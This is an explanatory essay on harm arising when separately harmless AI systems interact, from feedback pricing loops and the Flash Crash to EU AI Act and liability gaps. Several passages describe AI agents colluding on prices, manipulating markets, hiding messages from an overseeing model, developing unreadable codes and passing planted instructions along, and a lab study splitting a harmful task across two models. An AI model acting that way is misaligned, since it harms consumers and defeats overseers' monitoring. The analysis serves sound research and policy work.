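# Harm from interacting AI systems, and why product-style AI regulation tends to miss it

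## What interactive risk means, and the two kinds of law at issue

Two AI systems can each be harmless alone and still do damage when they run side by side. Suppose two companies sell software that charges electric cars when power is cheap. Each company has tested its program and allowed for how its own customers' cars affect the local price, but not for how the other company's cars do. One night, half the cars in a town run on one program and half on the other. When the first group starts to charge, the price rises and the second group stops. The price then falls, and the second group starts again all at once. If each reaction comes after a short delay, the swings can grow until a safety switch cuts the power to protect the cables, even though neither program has malfunctioned and nobody has attacked anything.

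The example is invented, but real markets have behaved similarly. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, share-trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped about a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. Critch and Russell (2023) use the crash in *TASRA*, a classification of large-scale dangers from AI, as their example of harm for which no one in particular is primarily responsible.

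Interactive risk is the chance that two or more AI systems will affect one another in a way that causes harm none of them would cause alone. The systems need not exchange messages. The charging programs affect one another only through the price of electricity. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) calls this indirect interaction, in which each system reacts to changes that the others have made in a shared environment.

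The same three researchers, at the Fraunhofer FOKUS institute in Berlin, also use a stricter concept, emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour of a whole system that nobody can deduce or explain from its individual components. Interactive risk is broader and includes harm that can be predicted. An engineer who examined both charging programs might well predict the swings, and the risk would still be interactive. Whether companies can foresee such harm is one of the main points in dispute, and a definition that required unpredictability would assume they cannot.

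Interactive risk and societal-scale harm can each occur without the other. Critch and Russell distinguish societal-scale harm from harm to individual persons. It affects a whole society or something it depends on, such as its financial system, though they also count harm to individuals if it is widespread enough. A long national blackout would be societal-scale, while an hour without power in one town would not. Darius and colleagues name a mistake in a decentralised, AI-run power grid as one possible cause of such a blackout. A single powerful system could also do harm on that scale without interacting with any other.

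### Where the idea stops

Interactive harm is most easily confused with a malfunction, such as a charging program with a faulty clock that draws full power at six in the evening, when demand is already high. The test is whether the harm would still happen without the other systems. The program with the faulty clock would overload the cables on its own, while neither of the two sound programs would. The distinction is less clear when a small fault in one system sets off large reactions in others. Singapore's framework for AI agents warns that one agent's mistake can quickly spread to others, as Nugteren reports in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*. The first mistake is an ordinary malfunction, but much of the damage comes from the interaction, and an investigator who stops at the first mistake will miss that cause.

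Misuse differs because a person wants the harmful result, or at least wants something that the system ought not to deliver. But the border is not always clear, because people can also misuse a combination of systems. Nugteren, a policy fellow at the Mila research institute in Quebec, cites an experiment in which Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) combined two language models that were each safe alone. The pair produced software with security holes in 43% of cases, against under 3% for the models separately. Nugteren treats this as a failure that came solely from interaction, which seems only partly right. The harm did need both models, but the paper is titled *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, and a court can hold an adversary to account. The result is good evidence that tests on single models miss some risks, but weaker evidence about harm that has no wrongdoer behind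 it.

Separate harms can also add up without the systems interacting. *Collective Societal Risks*, a study from Kommerskollegium, Sweden's National Board of Trade, deals with lawful AI products whose effects on society build up through repetition and scale. If ten million people each sleep a little worse because of the video feed on their own phone, the country is worse off, but each feed would have caused its share of the harm even if the others had never existed.

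A risk becomes interactive when one system's output changes what another system works with. Critch and Russell tell a fictional story in which employers use an algorithm to screen out applicants who are likely to be arrested. The people they reject stay unemployed, and some turn to theft. The police use the same algorithm, which counts unemployment as a predictor of property crime, so they arrest more unemployed people, and those arrests feed into the next round of predictions. Each rejection is a small, separate harm, but the employers' decisions change the data behind the police's decisions, so the total harm grows faster than it would if the separate harms only added up. It is hard to say whether this is two systems or one system used in two places, and the definition does not settle the question.

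### Agents under one roof and agents that meet in the open

Much of the current concern is about AI agents, meaning AI systems that pursue a goal over several steps by using tools and taking actions with little human direction. A company may run many of them inside one product, where one agent reads documents, another plans the work and others carry it out. The agents affect one another and can go wrong together, so the risk is interactive. This is the legally manageable case, though, because one company chose the agents, can test them together before sale and holds all the records, and an injured customer knows whom to claim against. Nugteren notes that the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 treat components that jointly influence a high-risk decision as a single AI system.

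With many products, one company makes the underlying general-purpose AI model (a model that can do many tasks and that others build on), a second turns it into an agent, and the customer sets it up. The three parties share responsibility, but they know of one another, and contracts usually connect them.

The hard case is when agents from unconnected companies interact, which common protocols such as Google's Agent2Agent and Anthropic's Model Context Protocol now make routine. An agent may pick its helpers while running, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that the original check on the product did not cover these helpers. The harm can then come from components that each comply with the rules, while responsibility is spread across several companies, none of which sees the whole system. The two charging companies are in this position, since they have no contract with each other and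 may not know that they operate in the same town.

### Product-style regulation

Product-style regulation requires each product to be checked against set requirements before sale and holds its maker responsible for it. European law regulates toys, lifts and machines, among other products, in this way. A lift shows why the approach works. It is clear where the lift ends and the building begins. A named manufacturer states the lift's intended purpose, meaning the use it is designed for, including how many people it can carry and how many floors it serves. Before the lift goes on sale, the manufacturer or an outside body checks it against the requirements for that use. Afterwards, the manufacturer watches for problems, and public authorities can step in.

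The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, applies this method to software. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, traces the Act to the New Legislative Framework, the EU's template for product-safety law, but notes that it is a hybrid because it also protects fundamental rights. The provider takes the lift-maker's place. A provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer is whoever uses the system under its own authority in a professional activity. For the systems under the strictest rules, the provider must assess and reduce risks, manage data quality, keep logs, write documentation and make human oversight possible. After the sale, the deployer oversees the system in use, the provider monitors its performance, and both report serious incidents.

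The European Commission describes four risk classes under the AI Act. The first consists of nine banned practices, such as social scoring. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025, and the ninth, which covers sexual imagery of real people without their consent and child sexual abuse material, applies from 2 December 2026. The second class is high-risk systems, which carry the full set of duties because of their use or the product they are part of. An amending law of July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as lifts and toys. Systems meant for public authorities and already in use before those dates have until 2 August 2030. The third class, which covers chatbots and deepfakes, has only transparency duties. These have applied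 since August 2026, although providers of generative systems already on sale have until 2 December 2026 to mark their systems' output. All other systems count as minimal or no risk, and the Act adds no rules for them. The Commission says this class includes the vast majority of AI systems in the EU.

As of October 2026, the full duties for high-risk systems do not yet bind anyone. Even when they do, much will depend on the purpose the provider states. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus, an AI system in critical infrastructure or in a product has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. The explanatory part of the law excludes systems meant solely for purposes such as convenience, efficiency or better performance. Software that finds the cheapest hour to charge a car seems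 clearly excluded. The new definition also covers components whose failure or malfunctioning endangers people or property, but nothing fails in the charging example. Both programs would probably stay outside the high-risk class, and each provider would have classified its product correctly.

General-purpose AI models fall outside the four classes and have had their own rules since August 2025. Providers of the most capable ones must also assess and reduce "systemic risk". In finance, Carey explains, this term means that failures cascade through institutions that depend on one another, which is close to interactive risk. The AI Act instead ties it to the high-impact capabilities of a single model, although the harms it covers are very broad and include the erosion of democratic processes. Many modest trading programs together could therefore create systemic risk in the financial sense without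 meeting the Act's definition.

### Liability

Liability law, by contrast, starts with someone who has suffered a loss and wants another party to pay for it. In the civil-law countries that make up most of the EU, a claimant must usually show three things, according to Botero Arcila (2023) in *AI Liability in Europe*: damage, a ground for holding the defendant responsible, and a causal link between the two. Lawyers in common-law countries such as the United States usually present these requirements as four. According to CEPA's *Europe Struggles to Address AI Liability*, the court must find out what went wrong, whether it breached a duty, and whether the breach caused the harm. People harmed by AI struggle to prove each of these points because they have no access to the logs and model documentation.

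Damage is a narrower idea than harm. Li, in *Risk regulation and tort damage in the era of AI*, warns that an infringement of fundamental rights may not count as damage in tort, the law of civil wrongs, even where regulators treat it as a risk worth controlling. Wachter, in *Loopholes in EU AI Regulation*, similarly objects that liability rules focus on material harm and leave out immaterial and societal harm. After the blackout, a shopkeeper can claim for spoiled food, but nobody can sue over the town's lost confidence in its power supply, because that loss belongs to no one in particular.

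The two main grounds of responsibility are fault liability and product liability. Fault liability is a duty to pay for harm caused by one's own careless or wrongful conduct. Product liability is a maker's duty to pay for harm caused by a defective product, whether or not the maker was careless. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt new rules that extend product liability to software. A charging program that does exactly what its maker designed it to do fits neither ground well. The claimant would have to argue that a careful company would have anticipated the other program, or that a product is defective if it cannot handle interactions with other programs.

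To decide causation, courts commonly start with the but-for test, under which a contribution is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. If removing either of two charging programs would have prevented the blackout, each company's contribution counts as a cause. With fifty programs in the same town, removing any single one might not have prevented the blackout. Each company's contribution would then fail the test, even though together they caused the blackout.

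Both kinds of law can apply to the same AI system. A system outside the high-risk class is still subject to general product-safety rules, which *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) describes as a safety net, and its maker can still be sued for damages. In practice, the two kinds of law differ in who has to act and when. Product-style regulation requires a company to look for certain dangers before anyone is hurt. Liability law doesn't require this, so it prevents harm only if companies change their conduct because they expect to pay damages.

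### Where opinions divide

There are four main positions on these two kinds of law. Critics of the AI Act say it omits interactive risks, and Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents* finds the same gap in the Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents, which assumes that each incident has one agent and one cause. Others say existing law already covers these risks, because the Act requires analysis of how high-risk systems interact with other systems, and because competition law and sector-specific rules also apply. A third group would rely on liability, so that the prospect of damages covers what regulators miss. A fourth wants rules for the network itself, such as requiring identifiers that show which agents took part in an exchange.

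Much of the disagreement is about whether anyone can foresee interactive harm and trace it afterwards, and whether the prospect of paying damages would prevent it. These questions are linked, because a company that doesn't expect a court to trace the harm back to it has little reason to spend money on avoiding it.

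## How harmless systems produce harm together

Whether anyone can foresee interactive harm depends partly on how it arises. A company could predict some of it with simple arithmetic if it had its competitors' figures. Other harm arises when systems learn from one another, and even someone who can inspect all of them may fail to predict it. A single incident can also combine several mechanisms.

### Feedback between systems

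Feedback occurs when a system's output affects its later input. For example, a pricing program sets a price, a competitor's program reads it and changes its own price, and the first program reads that new price. Depending on the programs' pricing rules, each round makes the original change larger or smaller.

In a well-known example from spring 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory at Berkeley looked on Amazon for Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, which was out of print. The site had 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91 (Eisen, 2011, *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*). The other new copy cost $2,198,177.95, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*.

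*Amazon's $24m book* (Braverman, 2011) quotes Eisen's reconstruction of how the two sellers set these prices. Once a day, profnath set its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one.

Neither rule is odd on its own. Profnath's rule kept its price less than 0.2% below its competitor's. Bordeebook's rule would suit a seller that does not own the book and plans to buy the cheaper copy once an order arrives. Either rule would have settled on a single price if the competitor's price had never moved. Together, the rules raised both prices by almost 27% a day, because each daily round multiplied them by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268.

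Ten such rounds multiply a price by about 10.8, which takes $2,198,177.95 to roughly $23.7 million. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) reports a matching peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. Profnath then noticed and stepped in. At this rate a price doubles about every three days, so a copy that started at $100 would have passed $2 million in six weeks.

Prices rise if the product of the two multipliers is above 1 and fall if it is below 1. If both sellers had used profnath's rule, the product would have been about 0.997, and both prices would have drifted towards zero unless someone had set a minimum. A seller that checks only its own multiplier cannot tell whether prices will rise or fall.

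The programs followed fixed rules and did not learn from data. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey for the Cooperative AI Foundation, calls them simple and the episode harmless. The case shows that even simple programs can create feedback, but it is poor evidence of how modern AI agents behave. Anyone who could see both rules could also have easily predicted the result.

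Interacting systems are harder to predict when they learn. Hammond and colleagues give the example of Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which action brings the most reward. Under modest conditions, a single program will settle on the best course of action. Several programs learning side by side can cycle between strategies forever, because each is adapting to others that keep changing. In theoretical models, chaotic behaviour, in which tiny differences at the start lead to very different results, becomes more common as the number of learners grows. As of early 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no case of such chaos in leading AI systems.

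### Many systems acting on one signal

Systems can also cause harm without reacting to each other. Suppose four firms sell home-energy agents that decide when to heat a household's water and charge its car, and each firm supplies 50,000 homes in the same region. When the electricity price drops below a certain level, each home draws an extra 3 kW, which adds 150 MW per firm. The local network has 500 MW to spare, so it can carry the extra 450 MW from any three firms. When all four add 600 MW, the network exceeds its limit and its safety equipment cuts the power.

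Testing one firm's agents would not reveal the problem, since they use less than a third of the spare capacity. Adding two competitors' agents to the test would still leave 50 MW in reserve. The harm appears suddenly, with no outage at 150, 300 or 450 MW and a regional blackout at 600 MW. Singling out one firm as having pushed demand past capacity would be arbitrary, because all four switched on at the same moment.

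The agents affect one another even though none responds to another, because each uses spare capacity that the others need. The harm is therefore interactive and not just a sum of separate harms, unlike the harm from the video feeds that each deprive their viewers of a little sleep. Three firms would do no harm without the fourth, so no firm has a share of the harm that it would have caused without the others.

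The shared signal can be information other than a price. Hammond and colleagues warn that agents with similar strategies can destabilise a market if they act on the same or closely related information. They add that the problem could grow if a handful of AI models make the decisions for a vast number of apparently different agents. Four home-energy firms may all have built on one model, which would interpret a weather forecast the same way for all 200,000 homes. Counting suppliers can therefore overstate how varied the agents are.

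Technically, the home-energy problem is easy to solve. If each home needs two hours of power and the agents spread the starting times evenly over six hours, no more than a third of the homes draw power at once, and the peak is 200 MW. But some customers would then miss the cheapest hours. If only one firm spread its starting times, its own peak would fall to 50 MW and the total to exactly 500 MW. This would prevent the blackout, but only that firm's customers would pay for it through higher electricity bills.

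Herding looks similar from outside but works by imitation. Darius and colleagues describe how it could develop in electricity trading:

1. A favourable forecast leads several trading programs to buy, which raises the price slightly.
2. Other programs, whose strategy is to follow price movements, buy as well and push the price further up.
3. The trade press reports the rise, and programs that scan the news treat the report as a new reason to buy.

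The price moves away from the real cost of generation until a power-station outage or a round of profit-taking brings it down. Removing the few programs that moved first in a herd might prevent the whole episode, whereas removing one firm in the home-energy example takes away only 150 MW.

### Prices that rise without an agreement

Pricing programs can keep prices high without anyone agreeing to it, which economists call tacit collusion. For example, two companies might run car-charging stations in the same town and buy electricity at 20 cents per kWh. Together they sell 1,000 kWh a day, and drivers always choose the cheaper station or split evenly if the prices are equal. Each company makes a profit of €50 a day if both charge 30 cents, and €100 if both charge 40 cents.

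One program tries 40 cents, and the other follows. Either could now cut its price to 39 cents, win all the customers and earn €190, €90 more than before. But if the competitor responds the next day and both prices return to 30 cents, the program that made the cut earns €50 a day less than it would have at 40 cents, so it loses the gain within two days. If the competitor's program responds within an hour, the extra sales bring in less than €4. A program that tries out prices and keeps the most profitable ones can therefore settle at 40 cents, even if its developer never thought about the competitor.

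Visible prices and quick reactions normally help customers, but here they help to keep the price up. Darius and colleagues add that competitors may buy pricing software from the same supplier, and its common rules can then align their prices without any contact between them. Customers lose money either way, but it is less clear that anyone has done wrong. Hammond and colleagues note that it is hard to say that a basic trading algorithm intends to collude. Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, would call such conduct deviant, meaning that it departs from how the systems ought to work, even if it breaks no explicit rule.

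Hammond and colleagues mention the fly book in their discussion of collusion, but it is a better example of feedback, because neither seller could profit from a price that no buyer would pay. Programs that adjust prices based on profit, by contrast, have an incentive to stop raising them when customers start to leave.

### Errors passed from agent to agent

When an AI agent passes on its work, it also passes on its mistakes. Suppose an agent summarises a document and gets 97% of the facts right, and the next agent works from the summary alone. If ten agents in a row are this accurate and none corrects an earlier mistake, about 74% of the facts are still correct at the end. After twenty agents, about 54% are. A buyer might still be satisfied with any one of these agents. Instructions can also degrade as agents pass them on, as Hammond and colleagues point out, so the last agent in a long chain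 may carry out a task that the customer never set.

Adding agents to check other agents' work helps only if they make different mistakes. Darius and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined welfare system in which public agencies use AI agents. One agency's agent labels an applicant high-risk, perhaps because of the neighbourhood where she lives. Agents at other agencies adopt the label, and each new decision cites the earlier ones. The agents may agree only because they share data and have similar designs, yet their agreement looks like confirmation.

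The error can then reinforce itself. The agencies inspect people with the mark more often and so find more violations among them, which seems to confirm the mark. Some of these people stop applying for benefits, and the system may record the drop in applications as a drop in need. This scenario is hypothetical. The study identifies no such network of agents in any welfare system, although it draws on the record of simpler programs such as SyRI, a Dutch fraud-detection system.

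Someone can also plant an error on purpose, such as an instruction that tells every agent to pass it on. If each affected agent passes it to one unaffected agent per round, the number of affected agents keeps doubling and reaches a million in twenty rounds. This begins as misuse, but the damage spreads through messages the agents exchange in their normal work.

### Combined abilities and shared resources

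Two systems together can do something that neither can do alone. Suppose a clinic uses one agent that can open patient records but cannot send anything out of the building, and another company's agent that can send email but cannot open records. Both companies have limited their products sensibly. If someone connects the two so that the email agent can get information from the other, the pair can send a patient's records to a stranger. Neither product has changed, so checking each one again separately would not reveal the problem. The two language models that Jones and colleagues used to write insecure software are a similar case, although the researchers combined them for that purpose.

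This mechanism can also weaken some safety measures. A developer may use one AI system to watch another, which works only if the two do not cooperate against the developer. Hammond and colleagues warn that language models could hide messages to each other in text that looks ordinary to an overseer.

Agents may also develop ways to coordinate that nobody designed. Darius and colleagues explain that this can happen when developers train several agents on a joint task and each agent sees only part of the situation. The agents try out signals, and training reinforces the ones that improve the joint result. Over time the signals become a short, efficient code that people cannot read. In a power grid, such a code might work well under familiar conditions but fail in an unusual disturbance, or when an attacker sends false signals. The operators would then struggle to work out what went wrong.

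Agents can deplete a shared resource together even when each one's ability is harmless, because the damage depends on the total they take. Five agents manage fishing fleets on a lake that holds 100 tonnes of fish. Whatever they leave doubles by the next season, up to the limit of 100 tonnes. If each fleet takes 10 tonnes, 50 remain and grow back to 100, and this can continue forever. If each takes 12 tonnes, 40 remain and grow to 80. The next catch leaves 20, which grow to 40. In the third season the fleets try to take 60 tonnes again and empty the lake.

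A fleet that limits its catch gains little if the others do not, because they can take the fish it leaves. Hammond and colleagues add that when one agent starts to take too much, others often respond by taking more, which speeds up the depletion. They also give the example of an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. One such assistant is a nuisance, but if thousands of people used one, diners without an assistant would be unable to book a table even though the restaurants were half empty.

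### Two ways of sorting the mechanisms

Hammond and colleagues sort failures by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate. In miscoordination, agents have the same goal but fail to work together, like two self-driving cars that swerve to the same side. In conflict, agents with different goals reach a result that could be better for at least one of them without being worse for any other. The emptied lake is a conflict in this sense, although nobody fought over it. In collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete.

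The survey then lists seven risk factors that can lead to these failures:

- information asymmetries, where some agents know things that others do not;
- network effects, where a small change in the agents or their connections alters the behaviour of the whole group;
- selection pressures, where training or competition favours undesirable behaviour;
- destabilising dynamics, such as feedback between systems that adapt to each other;
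- a lack of commitment and trust, which prevents agents from making deals that would help them all;
- emergent agency, where a group has goals or abilities that its members lack;
- multi-agent security, which covers the new ways to attack connected agents.

The three failures need different remedies. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating and at predicting what others will do. But conflict and collusion may get worse, because a more capable agent is also better at pursuing its own side's interest.

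The home-energy example could belong to either of the first two groups. All four firms want to avoid a blackout, and the survey treats goals as practically the same when a shared loss far outweighs any private gain. On that view, the firms have a coordination problem that better communication might solve. But each firm also wants the lowest bills for its customers. If households choose their agent by last month's bill, a firm that spreads its starting times will lose business. Selection pressure would then push the market back towards the blackout, even if the agents communicated perfectly.

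Darius and colleagues instead classify systems by the structure of their feedback, using four types defined by the researcher Jochen Fromm. In type I, the parts of a system produce an overall effect that does not act back on them. In type II it does, as when traders move a price and then react to it. A type II system is stable if some of the feedback reinforces a change and some dampens it, and unstable if all of it works in one direction. Type III systems have many feedback loops at once. Type IV covers the appearance of entirely new kinds of system, such as life or culture, which Darius and colleagues do not address.

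The study derives 17 risks, in seven groups, from two scenarios and a review of earlier research. The mechanisms above don't cover one of these groups, in which agents lose trust in a shared system and leave it, which can make the system fail for those who stay.

| Mechanism | Hammond and colleagues | Darius and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback between systems | Destabilising dynamics | Herding behaviour |
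| Action on a shared signal | Destabilising dynamics, network effects | No close match |
| Unplanned price coordination | Collusion | Tacit collusion |
| Errors passed on | Network effects | Initial signal propagation |
| Combined abilities | Emergent agency, multi-agent security | Lack of system-level safety |
| Depletion of a shared resource | Conflict | Mismanagement of shared resources |

The matches are approximate, and the gap in the third column is a weakness of the study's method. If the price signal is fixed in advance, the home-energy agents get no feedback from the network before the power fails. That makes the case type I, which the study excludes as irrelevant to interacting agents. The feedback-based classification therefore leaves out one of the simplest ways agents could black out a region. The study also classes tacit collusion as unstable, which seems doubtful because prices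 that rise together stop rising when customers leave and can remain at that level for a long time.

### When interaction makes a system steadier

Interaction between AI systems often does good. Agents can cover for one that fails and correct one another's mistakes. In a market, some programs sell when a price has risen far above what the goods are worth and buy when it has fallen far below. Darius and colleagues expect such programs to dampen the swings that trend-followers cause. Similarly, they argue that when AI models learn from web pages written by other AI models, quality can hold up if people correct the pages first. Without corrections, each generation of models may pick up the errors of the last.

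Dampening feedback alone can stabilize a system, as a thermostat does, or destabilize it, depending on how strong the combined response is and how late it comes. The rule that stability requires both reinforcing and dampening feedback is therefore too simple.

Suppose the four home-energy firms take on the new job of correcting the network's load whenever it differs from its target. Each firm's agents measure the difference and, one minute later, shift enough consumption to remove 60% of it. The load starts 100 MW too high. One firm working alone reduces the difference to 40 MW, then to 16 and then to about 6. Two firms together remove 120 MW and overshoot by 20, but their next correction leaves a difference of only 4 MW, so adding the second firm makes the network steadier. Three firms overshoot by 80 MW, then by 64 MW the other way, and take many rounds to settle. Four firms remove 240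 MW, which leaves the load 140 MW too low, and their next correction leaves it 196 MW too high. The swings keep growing, although all four firms respond in the right direction and any of them would do the job well alone.

In this simplified model, the load settles as long as the combined correction stays below 200% of the difference. A firm that knew how many others were correcting the same load could reduce its own correction to help keep the total below that limit. The same kind of overshoot can black out a town where two companies' programs each charge cars when electricity is cheap.

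Hammond and colleagues recommend a greater variety of agents because agents that differ are less likely to make the same move at the same moment. But variety steadies a market only if the differences offset each other. In one of the Fraunhofer scenarios, trend-followers and programs that trade against trends share an electricity market with programs that have learned to manipulate others. The manipulators make a few small purchases to imitate the start of a trend, wait for the trend-followers to push up the price, and then sell. According to the study, such a market would probably swing from one price bubble to the next, with no way to predict when each will burst.

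## What recorded cases and experiments show

Real incidents are harder to interpret than examples with invented numbers, because an investigator has to work out whether the damage needed several systems or whether one would have caused it alone. Researchers had enough data to try to answer that question for two market cases. The evidence on language models is more recent and comes mainly from laboratories.

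### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell by nearly 1,000 points, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Staff of the CFTC and SEC, the US regulators for futures and shares, wrote the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). It centres on the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index. Investors use the E-mini to bet on the US stock market as a whole or protect themselves against a fall.

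Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, quote the regulators' sequence of events at length. In New York time, it runs as follows:

1. At 2:32 p.m., with prices already unsteady and buyers becoming scarce, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion, as protection for shares it owned.
2. The company left the sale to an algorithm. Its target was 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.
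3. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell many times a second, took some of the contracts. Other traders bought E-minis and sold the matching shares, which carried the selling into the stock market.
4. By 2:45 the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts, and the remaining buy orders amounted to less than 1% of those at the start of the day.
5. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover.
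6. Many individual shares continued to fall. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. By 3:08 most prices had returned to normal.

The 9% rule made feedback possible. Suppose 20,000 contracts change hands in one minute, so the algorithm sells 1,800 in the next. If high-frequency traders pass contracts back and forth until volume reaches 40,000, the algorithm sells 3,600, even though no new buyer has arrived. CNNMoney reported that, in the regulators' account, the algorithm responded to rising volume by selling more. Euromoney's *Securities trading* found that some people in the industry were not convinced by the regulators' explanation.

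Kirilenko and colleagues, who had all worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors, could examine every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May. Of more than 15,000 accounts, they classified 16 as high-frequency traders. These accounts made up about 34% of trading volume in the three days before the crash and 29% on the day of the crash, but together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts. In the minutes before the crash, long-term investors sold about 30,000 more contracts than other long-term investors bought. The high-frequency traders could not have absorbed that surplus.

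The researchers also compared, second by second, how these traders' holdings moved with the price, and found no significant change in the pattern while the price was falling. The programs could still have contributed to the harm, because interacting systems can cause harm without any of them changing its behaviour. These programs normally sold contracts soon after buying them. Other traders wanted those contracts on most days, but too few did on 6 May.

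Kirilenko and colleagues judged the high-frequency traders more harshly in earlier versions of the same paper. In an early version, they concluded that the traders had not triggered the crash but had made the swings worse. In the 2014 version, they wrote that the traders had contributed to the crash without causing it. In the final version, they still report that the traders aggressively sold about 2,000 contracts just before the five-second halt, while prices fell significantly further. They draw no causal conclusion from how the traders' holdings moved with prices, because each affects the other.

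Part of the fall can be explained without algorithms. Selling 75,000 contracts in a market with few buyers will push the price down, even if all the buyers are human. Kirilenko and colleagues cite economic models in which a large enough order causes a crash without any bad news, because dealers will take on more risk only at a much lower price.

Another study, *The Flash Crash* by Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, offers suggestive evidence for a different cause. Traders normally connect markets by buying an asset where it is cheaper and selling it where it is more expensive, which lets a seller in one market reach buyers in the others. If these traders withdraw, the seller has to rely on local buyers, and the price drops much further. Menkveld and Yueshen report in INSEAD Knowledge that the shares whose prices first diverged between trading venues were also the first to crash. If this explanation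 is right, much of the harm came from programs that stopped connecting the markets, and a rule against strong reactions between programs might not have prevented it.

US regulators later accused a trader, Navinder Sarao, of placing large sell orders that he never intended to fulfil. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* quotes the CFTC's claim that he directly contributed to the crash. Even if he did, his orders could move the market only because other traders and their programs reacted to them.

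Most plausibly, one large, badly timed sale started the fall, and interaction between many companies' trading programs deepened it and spread it to individual shares. None of these studies measures how much smaller the crash would have been without the interaction. Critics of the AI Act sometimes simplify the case. For example, *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) describes automated trading systems reacting to each other and prices collapsing, but leaves out the initial sale.

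It was not unique. Kirilenko and colleagues point to a similar episode in the market for US government bonds in October 2014, and Menkveld and Yueshen mention others in 2013 and 2019. The 2013 episode followed a false report of explosions at the White House, which hackers had posted from the Associated Press's Twitter account. Many traders seem to have acted on one signal, although the signal itself was an attack.

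### Petrol prices in Germany

Petrol stations allow a cleaner comparison because they compete in many small local markets. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied how German stations' margins changed after pricing software became widely available in 2017. They compared stations with no local competitor against stations with one or two, and markets where only some stations used the software against markets where all of them did.

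The researchers did not know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from the prices. A station that suddenly starts changing its prices as such software would, and keeps doing so, has probably adopted it. Most of the changes they found occurred around the time the software became widely available, which supports the inference, but they will still have misclassified some stations.

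A second difficulty is that stations choose when to adopt. A station might buy the software just as a local competitor is weakening, when its margin would have risen anyway. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption decisions at the brands' headquarters to predict which stations would adopt. When a brand introduces software across its network, a station may get it for reasons that have little to do with local competition, which makes it easier to separate the software's effect from that of local conditions.

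Stations without a competitor did not gain from the software. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station had adopted it. In a 2020 version of the study, Assad and colleagues reported that margins in two-station markets did not change when one station adopted the software and rose 28% when both did. An increase of that size would raise a margin of 10 cents a litre to 12.8 cents, and a driver would pay €1.40 more for 50 litres.

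These results are hard to explain without interaction. If the software raised margins by predicting demand better, stations with no competitor should have benefited too. If it just set higher prices, margins should have changed somewhat even when only one station in a pair adopted it. The comparison comes close to removing one program from the market and seeing the harm disappear, which nobody could do for the Flash Crash.

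The study is less informative about how the programs kept prices up. They may have learned not to undercut each other or followed fixed rules that had the same effect. The researchers wrote of "AI adoption" in the 2020 version and of algorithmic pricing in the published article. The later term fits the evidence better, since they observed the prices and not the software.

A common supplier could also be responsible. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023), Clark and Ershov, two of the researchers, compare the supplier to a hub and the stations that use its software to spokes. The harm would still need more than one adopter, but there would be an obvious company to investigate. Fernández Ashman and colleagues state that prices rose because the algorithms began to react to each other, but the data do not establish this. They add that similar effects have appeared among the largest online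 retailers in the Netherlands and Belgium.

### Language models in the laboratory

In their experiment on insecure software, Jones and colleagues tested 15 pairs of language models. They used 100 programming tasks with three security weaknesses each, for a total of 300 cases. Each pair consisted of a capable model that refuses harmful requests and a less capable one that usually complies. The researchers split the work between the two models and counted an attempt as successful if the finished program worked and contained the weakness.

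The pair that reached 43% had the largest gain. On its own, the less capable model succeeded 2% of the time and the more capable one never did. The researchers also had each model do both parts by itself, to check whether splitting the task was enough. The success rates were then about 3% and zero, so the gain came from combining the two models.

Results for the other pairs varied widely. With the same capable partner, one weaker model's success rate rose from 24% to 50%, another's from 25% to 31%, and a third's from zero to only 4%. The first two were already unsafe alone, and testing them individually would have revealed that. For them, the experiment shows that combining models can make an existing danger worse.

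The measurements are also open to doubt because an AI model wrote the programming tasks and another, GPT-4, judged the results. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that security professionals would have judged the programs better, but having them check all 12,000 outputs would have cost too much. They expect the main result to hold because the gap between 3% and 43% is so large. It seems reasonable to conclude from this that the effect exists, but less reasonable to rely on its exact size.

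The researchers, acting as an attacker, decided what each model received. The models, which came from different developers, did not meet by chance or choose to work together. The 43% figure dates from 2024, and developers have since replaced those models several times. Jones and colleagues found that success generally rose with the ability of both models, and they predicted that the problem would grow. Their figures cannot establish whether it has, because newer models differ in both what they can do and what they refuse.

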